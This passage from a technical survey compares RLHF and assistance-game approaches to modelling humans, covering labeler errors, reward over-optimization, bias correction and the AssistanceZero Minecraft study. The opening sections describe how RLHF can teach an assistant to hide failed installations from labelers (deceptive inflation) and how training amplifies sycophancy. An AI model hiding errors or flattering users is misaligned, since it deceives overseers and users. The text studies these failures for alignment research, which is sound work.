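Suppose, for example, that skipping an installation is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed one with the error hidden is worth −6, because nobody will know to fix it. An empty log could mean that the assistant skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. If the labeler gives a hidden failure a probability of one half, they will value an empty log at −3, which is better than −5, so the reward model learns to favor hiding errors. Showing the error would earn more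 reward only if the labeler put that probability above five sixths.

Lang and colleagues make this general. They assume that labelers follow the Boltzmann formula, but apply it to the value they expect given what they saw, instead of the true value. Ordinary RLHF then learns how good things look. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value as the labelers estimate it. The two differ by the labelers' errors:

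$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where E⁺ is the average amount by which labelers overestimate and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate. Now compare a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J with one that is best by J but not by J_obs. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger for it. Either E⁺ has gone up, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or E⁻ has gone down at a cost in true value, which they call overjustification. At least one must happen.

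The paper illustrates overjustification, the less familiar error, with a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor and could describe the week's work in 15 minutes. If the student spends the whole hour describing it, the advisor gets a more accurate picture of the work, but they never discuss what to do next. An assistant overjustifies when it fills a log with details nobody wants so that a suspicious labeler will believe it did the job.

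The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always produce the same observations. The result also depends on labelers not knowing the policy. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would expect the hidden errors, so J_obs would equal J. Lang and colleagues consider the Boltzmann assumption optimistic because real labelers also make other mistakes. In their experiments with simulated labelers, the assistant began hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted.

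The remedy is to model what labelers believe when they see a given log, and to fit the reward to those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this on four simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF had failed. It led to the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those to luck. Even when the model of the labeler is exactly right, the labels sometimes don't contain enough information to determine the reward. If a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors, we can't learn by comparing logs how much the labeler minds the setting. When the labels do contain enough information, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the reward. But someone has to specify those beliefs, which can differ between labelers, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated computer system.

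### Why optimization makes these errors worse

A reward model with a slight bias might seem only slightly harmful. How much harm it does depends on how hard the policy is trained against it. Recall that the best policy reweights each reply by the exponential of r/λ, so a lower penalty λ means harder training. Shapira and colleagues derive from this how much any behavior changes in frequency. If g is 1 for replies that show the behavior and 0 for the rest, the change is

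$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\lambda}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big]}$$

Training makes a behavior more common if it tends to occur in replies with a large exponential weight, whatever the reason for that weight. Suppose a chatbot endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and endorsing it adds 0.5 to a reply's score, with everything else equal. With the same bias in the reward model, training raises the rate to 29% at a λ of 1 and to 97% at a λ of 0.1.

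Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of this effect with best-of-N sampling. Increasing N made endorsement more common on prompts where endorsing replies had the higher average score, and less common on the others. So optimization can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, depending on what the reward model learned from the labels.

In the three-reply example, training can help at first and then do damage. The policy starts out giving A, B and C equally often, then trains on their fitted scores of 0, 0.53 and −0.99.

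| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.24 |
| 2 | 34% | 45% | 21% | 2.38 |
| 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% | 2.37 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 72% | 3% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0% | 1.02 |

Mild training mostly removes C, the worst reply. Stronger training replaces A with B and leaves people worse off than no training would. The reward model's score rises with each row of the table, so an engineer who watched only that score would think the replies were steadily improving.

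Gao and colleagues measured this pattern, called over-optimization, in 2023, using a fixed reward model in place of human labelers. True reward first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then fell.

Aouad and colleagues, whose work on noisy labels came up earlier, have since added the amount of data to this picture. In their theoretical model, the true values of replies follow a normal distribution with spread s, and a fraction p of all replies are relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method of using the labels can improve the average true reward by more than

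$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

With 300,000 comparisons and one relevant reply in a thousand, the logarithm is about 6.4. Letting the policy move further than that cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 17%.

This limit comes from having too few labels rather than biased ones, and more labels raise it slowly. Adding labels would not change the three-reply table, which already assumes an unlimited number.

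### Correcting a bias someone has noticed

If engineers know that scores rise with length, they can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) while training a small chatbot against a current reward model. The strongest penalty cut the average reply from 204 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 170, as intended. It also cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, from 56% to 41%. The chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

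A plausible explanation is that hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them. Reward models also already score confident answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, because correcting one bias pushes the policy toward a correlated one. They also studied 14,375 replies from eight chatbots to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and found that replies taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it had no clear effect on sycophancy in their own training runs.

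Standard tests can miss this because they score a fixed set of replies, and the damage appears in replies the policy writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it uses the true reward. Engineers have to train or select with the corrected reward and then measure what else changed, such as confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was published with enough results to show that the bias had gone without another taking its place.

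Fein and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, correct the reward model by editing its internal activations. They average the activations on padded answers and on concise ones, take the difference as a direction that represents length, and remove the component along that direction before the model computes a score. This narrowed the gap in scores between padded and concise answers without making the reward model less accurate overall. The method also worked for hedging but did not work well for sycophancy, perhaps because agreement depends on what the user believes and has no single direction.

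*BA-DPO* (2026) includes the bias in its model of the labeler. It builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Engineers name an attribute, such as length, and the method models each labeler as having an additive bias toward it, which is the sum of an average shared by all labelers and a deviation specific to that labeler. The method removes the shared average, while the deviations describe how labelers differ.

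To remove the length term bℓ, an engineer has to assume that length deserves no credit, and cannot test this assumption against the data. In the formula at the start of this section, bℓ could equally be part of r, so a labeler who values length and one who mistakes it for quality give identical labels. The assumption is false for questions that need long answers, and making it can lead a reward model to score short wrong answers above long correct ones, as the newer reward models did.

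For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the trained policy that stops training from making endorsement more common. The change is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the score of every reply that endorses a false belief. In the earlier example, where endorsing added 0.5 to the score, the penalty is 0.5. To apply it, engineers need to know which beliefs are false and which replies endorse them. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a reply can endorse one by omission. Any automatic detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them.

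## How an assistance policy uses its model of the user

An assistance policy uses its human model to interpret the user's last action and to predict the next one, so a wrong model can cause errors in the interpretation and the prediction at the same time.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by its parts:

- a set of states S, where a state describes the situation that both players can see
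- a set of actions for the human, A^H, and another for the assistant, A^R (R for robot)
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which gives the probability of each next state
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which is the true θ, and only the human sees which
- a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players share
- a starting distribution over states and reward parameters, which both players know
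- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At each step both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other chose. The human's policy, π_H(a^H | s, θ), gives the probability of each human action in a given state for a person who wants θ. The assistant cannot see θ, so its policy π_R depends on the history h of states and actions so far. Laidlaw and colleagues write the joint return of the two policies over T steps as

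$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Both players want to maximise J, and the return depends on θ rather than on whether the human approves. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive that RLHF can create, since an assistant gains nothing by hiding a failed installation from someone who wanted the software installed. But the assistant can't observe R while it works. It has to estimate the reward from the user's behaviour, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the assistant's human model.

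### Why a fixed human model simplifies the problem

Suppose engineers settle on one human policy and look for the best response to it. The user then becomes part of the environment, as predictable or unpredictable as the weather. If the assistant takes action a^R in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

$$P(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

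Only one decision-maker is left, and the only unknown, θ, never changes. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of decisions in which part of the state is hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this result to Shah and colleagues (2020) and call the one-player version an assistance POMDP.

The assistant's belief b(θ) is the probability it gives to each possible θ. When the user takes action a^H in state s, Bayes' rule changes the belief to

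$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

The transition rule cancels out because, once the assistant knows both actions, the next state provides no further information about θ. The assistant's best action depends on the past only through the current state and belief.

The human policy, π_H, appears in both equations. The update uses it as the likelihood for inferring θ from the user's action, and the next-state equation uses it to predict what the user will do.

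### A belief update with numbers

The block-building task in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* is small enough to work out by hand. It starts with two stacked blocks, and the user wants one of two shapes, each of which needs two more blocks. The wide shape needs both at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The user places the next block and the assistant places the last. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

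Say the assistant starts with a 30% belief in the wide shape. Its human model is a person who acts as if they were building alone. Such a person always places a block their shape needs, and picks at random when either position would do. Someone who wants the wide shape therefore always builds at the side, and someone who wants the tall one does so half the time. The user places a block at the side:

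$$b'(\text{wide}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5} = 0.46$$

The move is evidence for the wide shape, but the assistant still assigns a higher probability to the tall one. Counting both blocks, the expected reward is 2 × 0.46 = 0.92 for putting the last block at the side and 2 × 0.54 = 1.08 for putting it on top. The assistant puts it on top and completes the tall shape.

A user who wanted the wide shape had no way to get it. If they had put their block on top, the assistant would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape and completed it with a block at the side. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that this happens whenever the assistant initially gives the wide shape a probability below one third.

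Assuming a more rational user doesn't help much. For a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1, who sometimes misplaces blocks, the updated belief is 0.43. As β grows, the belief levels off at 0.46, because even a perfect builder of the tall shape starts at the side half the time. Very high values of β can also hurt performance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational a robot expected its human guide to be in a simulated navigation task, and the robot did best at an intermediate setting. When it expected near-perfect routes, many different goals predicted the same route, so the route gave it less information about the goal.

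A different human model reverses the assistant's decision. Suppose the user anticipates how the assistant will react, and so always builds at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. If the assistant knows this, it becomes 100% certain of the wide shape when it sees a block at the side, and completes that shape. If it wrongly assumes that the user is acting as if alone, the pair earns 0 points instead of 2.

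A wrong model can also be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person who makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If it assumes that people make two staples only when θ is below one third, seeing two staples leaves it with a mean θ of 1/6. If it will learn nothing more, it does best by acting as if θ were 1/6. It therefore makes 90 staples, worth an estimated 75, rather than 50 of each kind, worth 50.

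Suppose the person actually makes two staples whenever θ is below one half. The correct mean is then 1/4, which lowers the value of 90 staples to 67.5. Making 90 staples is still the best choice, so the robot's mistake does no harm. An error in the likelihood matters when it pushes the belief across a point where the best action changes. In the block example that point is 50%, and the assistant's belief stopped just short of it.

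### Forecasting what the user will do next

The forecast matters whenever the user's next action depends on what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant in the block example could ask which shape the user wants, with a 0.2-point penalty for the interruption. If its human model predicts a truthful answer, the expected score is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 for asking and 1.08 for guessing, so it asks. If the model predicts that users ignore questions, the expected score for asking falls to 0.88, so the assistant guesses. An assistant whose human model doesn't include replies will never ask a question, even if real users would answer.

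An assistant's forecasts of the user's behavior also affect how readily it acts on a guess. If its human model predicts that the user will always remove misplaced blocks at once, the assistant expects a wrong guess to do little harm. But when real users don't notice misplaced blocks or don't bother to remove them, the blocks stay.

The human policy π_H(a^H | s, θ) assumes that behaviour depends only on the current state s and the goal θ, but people also act on what they remember. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models a user with imperfect memory and an assistant that decides which past observations to remind them of. The assistant needs beliefs about the user's memory. These beliefs may grow more complicated as the interaction goes on, and standard planning methods often work poorly with so many possibilities.

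A user who is still learning causes similar trouble. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes how hard it was to find the best robot policy when the hidden information was the person's changing beliefs instead of a few fixed reward parameters. Engineers have a practical reason to choose a human model they know is too simple, because a more realistic one may give them a problem they can't solve.

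### When the user has expectations too

When the human policy is fixed, the user does not adapt to the assistant. In the full game both players can adapt, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest joint return. In such a pair, the user chooses actions partly for their effect on the assistant's belief, as a person does when teaching. The human model must therefore include what the user expects the assistant to do.

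Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is also a one-player problem with a hidden state. The one player is an imagined coordinator who sees what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator tells the assistant what to do and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The problem has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where |S| and |Θ| are the numbers of states and goals. Cooperative games in general are much harder because each player's private observations keep accumulating.

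With 2 human actions and 20 goals, the coordinator still has just over a million rules to choose from. A more basic difficulty is that no coordinator exists. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot program people to follow the human half of the plan.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead let the two players learn from repeated play. In every round the human sees a goal and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. Even a game with ten goals and five actions per player has about 30 billion pairs of policies, too many for the players to try them all. The researchers give efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, earn the players at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm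 can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computing problems that most theorists believe are different are in fact the same.

That guarantee assumes that the human follows the algorithm written for their role. It replaces an assumption about how people act with one about how they learn, and it does not cover people who learn in some other way.

### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft game

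Previously solved assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, so an assistant could list a probability for each. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the Minecraft game to have far too many goals for that. Two players share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal θ is a finished house from a collection that people had built for an earlier study. The test houses do not appear in training.

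Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, most of which are invalid at any given moment. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the grid closer to the finished house and loses 1 point if it takes the grid further away. Some useful work, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of θ, but adding the final decorations requires a lot.

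Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when higher rewards than expected follow them. PPO easily learns to build a known house, but it failed to train an effective assistant. Part of the reason is that the players share the reward, so the assistant's score also changes with blocks it never touched. Sensible guesses also often lose points. If the assistant is 60% sure of a block, placing it gains 0.2 points on average but loses a point four times in ten. Early in training, when the assistant's guesses are poor, the clearest pattern in the rewards is that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points. The assistant therefore learns to build almost nothing and never gets the practice it needs to guess better.

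AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a system that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which plans by simulating possible continuations. AlphaZero can work out exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end. An assistant can't do either, because the next state depends on the user's move and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero has to predict both. Its network takes in the history and has four heads, or output layers:

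- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The reward-parameter head gives, for every location in the grid, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the user could take next.

The reward-parameter head supplies the belief about θ and the human-action head supplies the forecast.

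In each simulation the search starts from the current history h and picks the assistant action with the highest value of

$$Q(h, a^R) + c\,\pi(a^R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a^R)}$$

Q is the average result of that action in earlier simulations, π is the policy head's probability for it, N counts how often the search has tried each action, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. The search then draws a user action from the human-action head, works out the resulting grid, and estimates the reward as

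$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

Here h′ is the history with the simulated actions added, and p̂ comes from the reward-parameter head. A simulated move by the user therefore changes the simulated belief, just as a real move would. The sum covers more than 10^400 houses, but it can be computed from the probabilities for a single location, because whether a block is right depends only on what the house has there. The simulation continues until it reaches a history that the search hasn't visited before, where the value head estimates the remaining reward.

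During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations before each move. The policy head learns to match the search's choices, and the value head learns to predict the rewards that followed. The reward-parameter head learns to predict the actual house, and the fourth head learns to predict the user's actual moves. The simulator records both. Because the reward-parameter head tended to fit the latest houses too closely, Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty that keeps its predictions near its earlier ones.

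The table compares assistants over 1,000 houses. A model trained to imitate human players took the user's part.

| Assistant | House completed | User's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search when tested | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

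The best version of PPO got a reward only for the blocks it placed, and extra training in choosing the right block type. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the user from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Memory was essential to AssistanceZero. In a smaller test, an assistant whose network had layers that carry information from one step to the next built 25.2% of the house. Without those layers it built −0.6%, meaning its mistakes slightly outweighed its help. Evidence about the house is spread across many of the user's past moves, and an assistant without memory loses most of it.

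At test time, the assistant built 27.0% of the house with search and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error. Its advantage over PPO therefore doesn't come from extra computation at each move. By the end of training, the policy head has already learned to output the moves that search would recommend.

AssistanceZero's reward-parameter head learns to predict the house from the history, using games in which the human model makes all the user's moves. It never applies Bayes' rule explicitly, but the better it learns this, the closer its predictions come to the belief that Bayes' rule would give with that human model, including that model's errors. The policy and value heads learn from the same games, so engineers who later found a better human model would have to retrain the assistant to use it.

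### Eight models of a Minecraft player

The choice of human model for training is therefore a major decision. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models against recordings of real players, but had only 18 episodes from five people. In half of the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the goal.

Two of the models were trained without human data to build houses for reward, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model also got a bonus for acting unpredictably, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three others were trained to imitate the recordings by predicting a person's next action from the situation and the previous moves. One learned from people building alone, one from people building with a helper, and the combined model from all 18 episodes.

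The last three models use a method called piKL, which runs a tree search for high-reward actions but starts from an imitation model's probabilities and stays close to them. It approximately maximises reward minus a KL penalty, as RLHF does, but its penalty is for departing from human behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how well each model predicted real players by its cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person did, so lower is better. They also let each model build houses alone and compared its speed with that of real people. The table shows four of the eight models and their cross-entropy for people building alone.

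| Human model | Cross-entropy | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Combined imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL-combined | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the combined imitation model typically gave the action the person took a probability of about 15%, while the PPO model gave it about one in 200,000. Picking at random from all 20,000 actions would have scored better than the PPO model, at about 9.9. The PPO model puts nearly all its probability on the efficient move and almost none on the detours and pauses of real players.

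Laidlaw and colleagues report only one setting for the PPO model's randomness. At that setting, the model built more than three times as much as people did in the first three minutes, much like a Boltzmann model with β set far too high. This is strong evidence against treating Minecraft players as nearly perfect builders, but weaker evidence against Boltzmann rationality in general. A noisier version might have predicted people better, although adding noise would not reproduce their habits.

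The imitation models, by contrast, predict single actions well but build slowly, probably because small errors add up. One odd move leads to a situation that the recordings don't cover, where the next prediction is worse. The piKL models are slightly less accurate but build at close to the pace of real players. The balance between accuracy and speed depends on one constant in the search. At one setting that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, piKL-combined predicted people better than in the table, with a cross-entropy of 1.91, but had built only 65% of the house after ten minutes. At another setting, it built faster than people but predicted them worse.

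All the imitation models use memory, although the formal definition of a human policy allows it to depend only on the state and θ. Without memory, the combined model's cross-entropy rises from 1.89 to 2.13. Memory may help because a person's earlier actions indicate whether they are a beginner or an expert.

The combined models also predict people less well when a helper is present. Cross-entropy rises from 1.89 to 1.99 for combined imitation and from 1.98 to 2.20 for piKL-combined. The rise may be larger for piKL-combined because piKL plans as if the other player will do nothing, so it never leaves a wall for the assistant to finish.

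Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, with more of the house built and fewer actions needed from the user. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. Combined imitation predicted single actions most accurately but did not produce the best assistants, so cross-entropy alone is a poor way to choose a human model for training. An assistant learns little about the second half of a house if the simulated user it trains with gets stuck halfway through.

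These cross-test results call for some caution because six of the eight test users learned from the same 18 episodes. An assistant trained with one of those six is tested mostly with users that closely resemble its training partner. Only tests with real players could show whether it had learned to help people in general.

### Tests with real players

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with piKL-combined and tested it with 16 people. Each person first built a house alone for practice. They then built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an experienced human player, and with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

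| Assistant | Mean helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed by how well it learned from corrections.

A human model based on five people was good enough to train an assistant that helped 16 people build houses it had never seen. This is encouraging for assistance policies, but the test was easier than most real uses. Participants saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint over the game, so they always knew exactly what they wanted. Someone planning a kitchen or writing an essay often doesn't, and the model cannot represent a user who changes their mind about θ. Mistakes were also easy to fix, since anyone could break a wrong block.

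The study doesn't show that assistance policies are better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full RLHF baseline. RLHF usually trains a single agent, and its standard methods are hard to apply when there is a second player. For chatbots, labelers compare conversations that differ only in the last reply. In Minecraft, the equivalent would be to compare single actions. More than half of these are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up.

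They used supervised fine-tuning instead, the stage before RLHF in chatbot training, reasoning that it often performs nearly as well as RLHF for language models. They first trained a network to predict the combined imitation model's moves over 10,000 simulated episodes without seeing the goal, then fine-tuned it to copy the human helper. With piKL-combined as the user, the fine-tuned assistant built only 2.9% of the house, against 26.0% for AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero had the advantage of training with that same user model, but real players also rated it higher. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine episodes with a human helper to copy, so some of the gap may come from a shortage of examples.

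## What separates the two designs, shown on one example

It is tempting to say that RLHF has an implicit human model and an assistance policy has an explicit one. That runs together three questions whose answers can differ:

- Is the human model a fixed formula, or does it have a richer structure that engineers can fit?
- Does the system use it only in training, or also while acting?
- Do engineers fit it to a pool of people, or to the person the system is helping?

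The table shows how four systems from earlier sections answer them.

| System | Human model | Used while acting? | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry reward model | One formula | No | A pool of labelers |
| Reward model with labeler parameters | The formula plus terms for each labeler | No | Each labeler |
| Fern and colleagues' door-opening assistant | Route probabilities for each goal | Yes | The player present |
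| AssistanceZero without search | Imitation plus planning | Only through its trained weights | Five recorded players |

Reward learning can use a human model as rich as any assistant's. Rohin Shah, who has worked on both designs, gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2020). If researchers know the true rewards in half of a set of tasks, they can use those tasks to learn how people plan, including their systematic mistakes, and then infer the rewards in the other half. This works only if people plan the same way in both halves. Shah calls this version unrealistic because someone has to know half the rewards already.

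An assistance policy may have no separate human model once it is deployed. AssistanceZero performs as well without search, using only its policy head. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) trained a network with memory for each model of a person who is still learning which option gives the most reward. Each network outputs probabilities for the assistant's actions, so it has no separate β that someone could change.

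The training method also doesn't fully determine how a system behaves. Shah pointed out on another podcast, TalkRL, that learning from human feedback can produce a system that acts like an assistant. A chatbot trained with RLHF can ask what the user wants if labelers reward such questions. But Laidlaw and colleagues argue that comparing single replies discourages clarifying questions. They suggest training chatbots in an assistance game instead, where one language model simulates a user with a task and another evaluates whether the conversation completed it. The simulated user's behavior would then be the human model.

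AssistanceZero infers which house the current user wants, but its model of how players choose actions comes from recordings of five people. Fern and colleagues' assistant adjusted to both the player's goal and how the player chose actions.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, roughly how much their actions can influence what happens later, instead of inferring what they want. Part of the motivation is that a slightly wrong reward function can make an assistant directly harmful. But an empowerment objective also rests on the assumption that people are better off with more influence over what happens, which may not be true of someone who just wants a report written.

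### The likelihood that both designs can share

Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a single formula for many kinds of human behaviour. It treats whatever a person does as a choice c from a set of options C. A grounding function ψ turns each option into a course of robot behaviour ξ, or a distribution over several, so that it has a reward. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann formula:

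$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

When a person compares two outputs, the choice set C contains those outputs and each one stands for itself, which gives Bradley–Terry. When a person switches a robot off, C contains "off" and "do nothing", because the person could have done nothing. "Off" corresponds to the robot staying where it is for the rest of the time, and "do nothing" to the robot carrying on with its plan. The robot can therefore treat being switched off as a comparison in which the person preferred it to stay where it was rather than carry on with its plan.

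The formula also explains why a robot shouldn't take instructions too literally. Standing still is consistent with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said so, since that instruction is also in C.

An assistance policy can use the same formula for the user's next move. C is then the set of actions open to the user, and the value of each action is the total reward it should lead to. This gives a human policy π_H that an assistant can put into Bayes' rule. Evidence from training and from use can even go into one calculation. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is known, their probabilities multiply:

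$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, C_i)$$

A robot could learn from demonstrations in training, then from a user's corrections, then from the user switching it off. The same choice formula can model all three kinds of evidence, with a different β for each, so the formula alone doesn't separate the two designs.

The two designs do tend to differ in how sure anyone can be of C. A labeler's options are on the screen, but an assistant watching someone act has to guess what else that person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. If the robot knew this, it would put only the expensive packet in C. The purchase would then have probability 1 whatever the shopper likes,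 so it would carry no information about their preferences. A robot that puts both packets in C concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Getting C wrong doesn't always hurt. Freedman and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average if the person would make the same choice from either the robot's set or their own, and if any pairing of the two sets is as likely as the same pairing swapped. The errors can do harm when the best option in C wasn't available to the person. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst option in C, and the robot learns nearly the opposite of what they want.

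Labels can have this problem too. A labeler who only skimmed one of two drafts is in a similar position to the shopper. Still, making someone read two drafts is easier than listing everything a user might have done in a kitchen.

### What assistance gains by joining learning and acting

Shah and colleagues (2020) set out the case for assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, and Shah explained it on TalkRL. In their terms, reward learning has two modules. One interacts with the person and produces a belief b(θ) about what they want. The other takes that belief as given and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward:

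$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, J_\theta(\pi)$$

where J_θ(π) is the return of policy π for a person who wants θ. Assistance combines the modules, so a plan can include learning more about θ later on.

Reward learning turns out to be a special case of assistance, with one phase in which the person communicates and another in which the robot acts without learning anything more. An assistant is free to divide its time this way. If Π₂ is the set of policies that do, and Π is the set of all assistant policies, then

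$$\max_{\pi_R \in \Pi} J(\pi_H, \pi_R) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi_R \in \Pi_2} J(\pi_H, \pi_R)$$

because Π contains everything in Π₂.

Shah's main example of the advantage of assistance over reward learning is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need the same crust, so an assistant can make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her about the filling and finish the pie. A robot that uses reward learning has to either wait for Alice before starting or guess the filling, with a one in three chance of being right if all three are equally likely.

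Joining the modules also keeps questions relevant. A household robot designed only to learn θ might ask Alice what time she eats dinner, what color she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens came from Mars. Every answer gives some information about θ. The robot has to consult its plans and its predictions about the world to know that the Martian question can wait. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* proposes choosing the kind of feedback expected to be most informative about the reward, with an allowance for the burden on the person. In its test environments, demonstrations were most informative early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Choosing feedback this way is sensible for learning θ, but a very informative answer can still make no difference to what the robot does next.

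An assistant can learn from what someone is doing and help them with it straight away. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the assistant can fetch the mixing bowl. A reward learner could watch her bake this pie and help with the next one.

Shah says that alternating learning and acting, for example in blocks of ten steps, doesn't bring the same benefits if the modules still don't share information. In the pie example, nothing would make the acting module stop at the crust, because its plan wouldn't account for the answer Alice is going to give.

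The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, similarly lists the flow of preference information from human to machine at runtime as a key characteristic of the kind of AI it wants to build, in its progress report (CHAI, 2020).

I find the argument convincing within its assumptions, but the inequality above compares policies using a single human policy, π_H, and assumes that π_H is correct.

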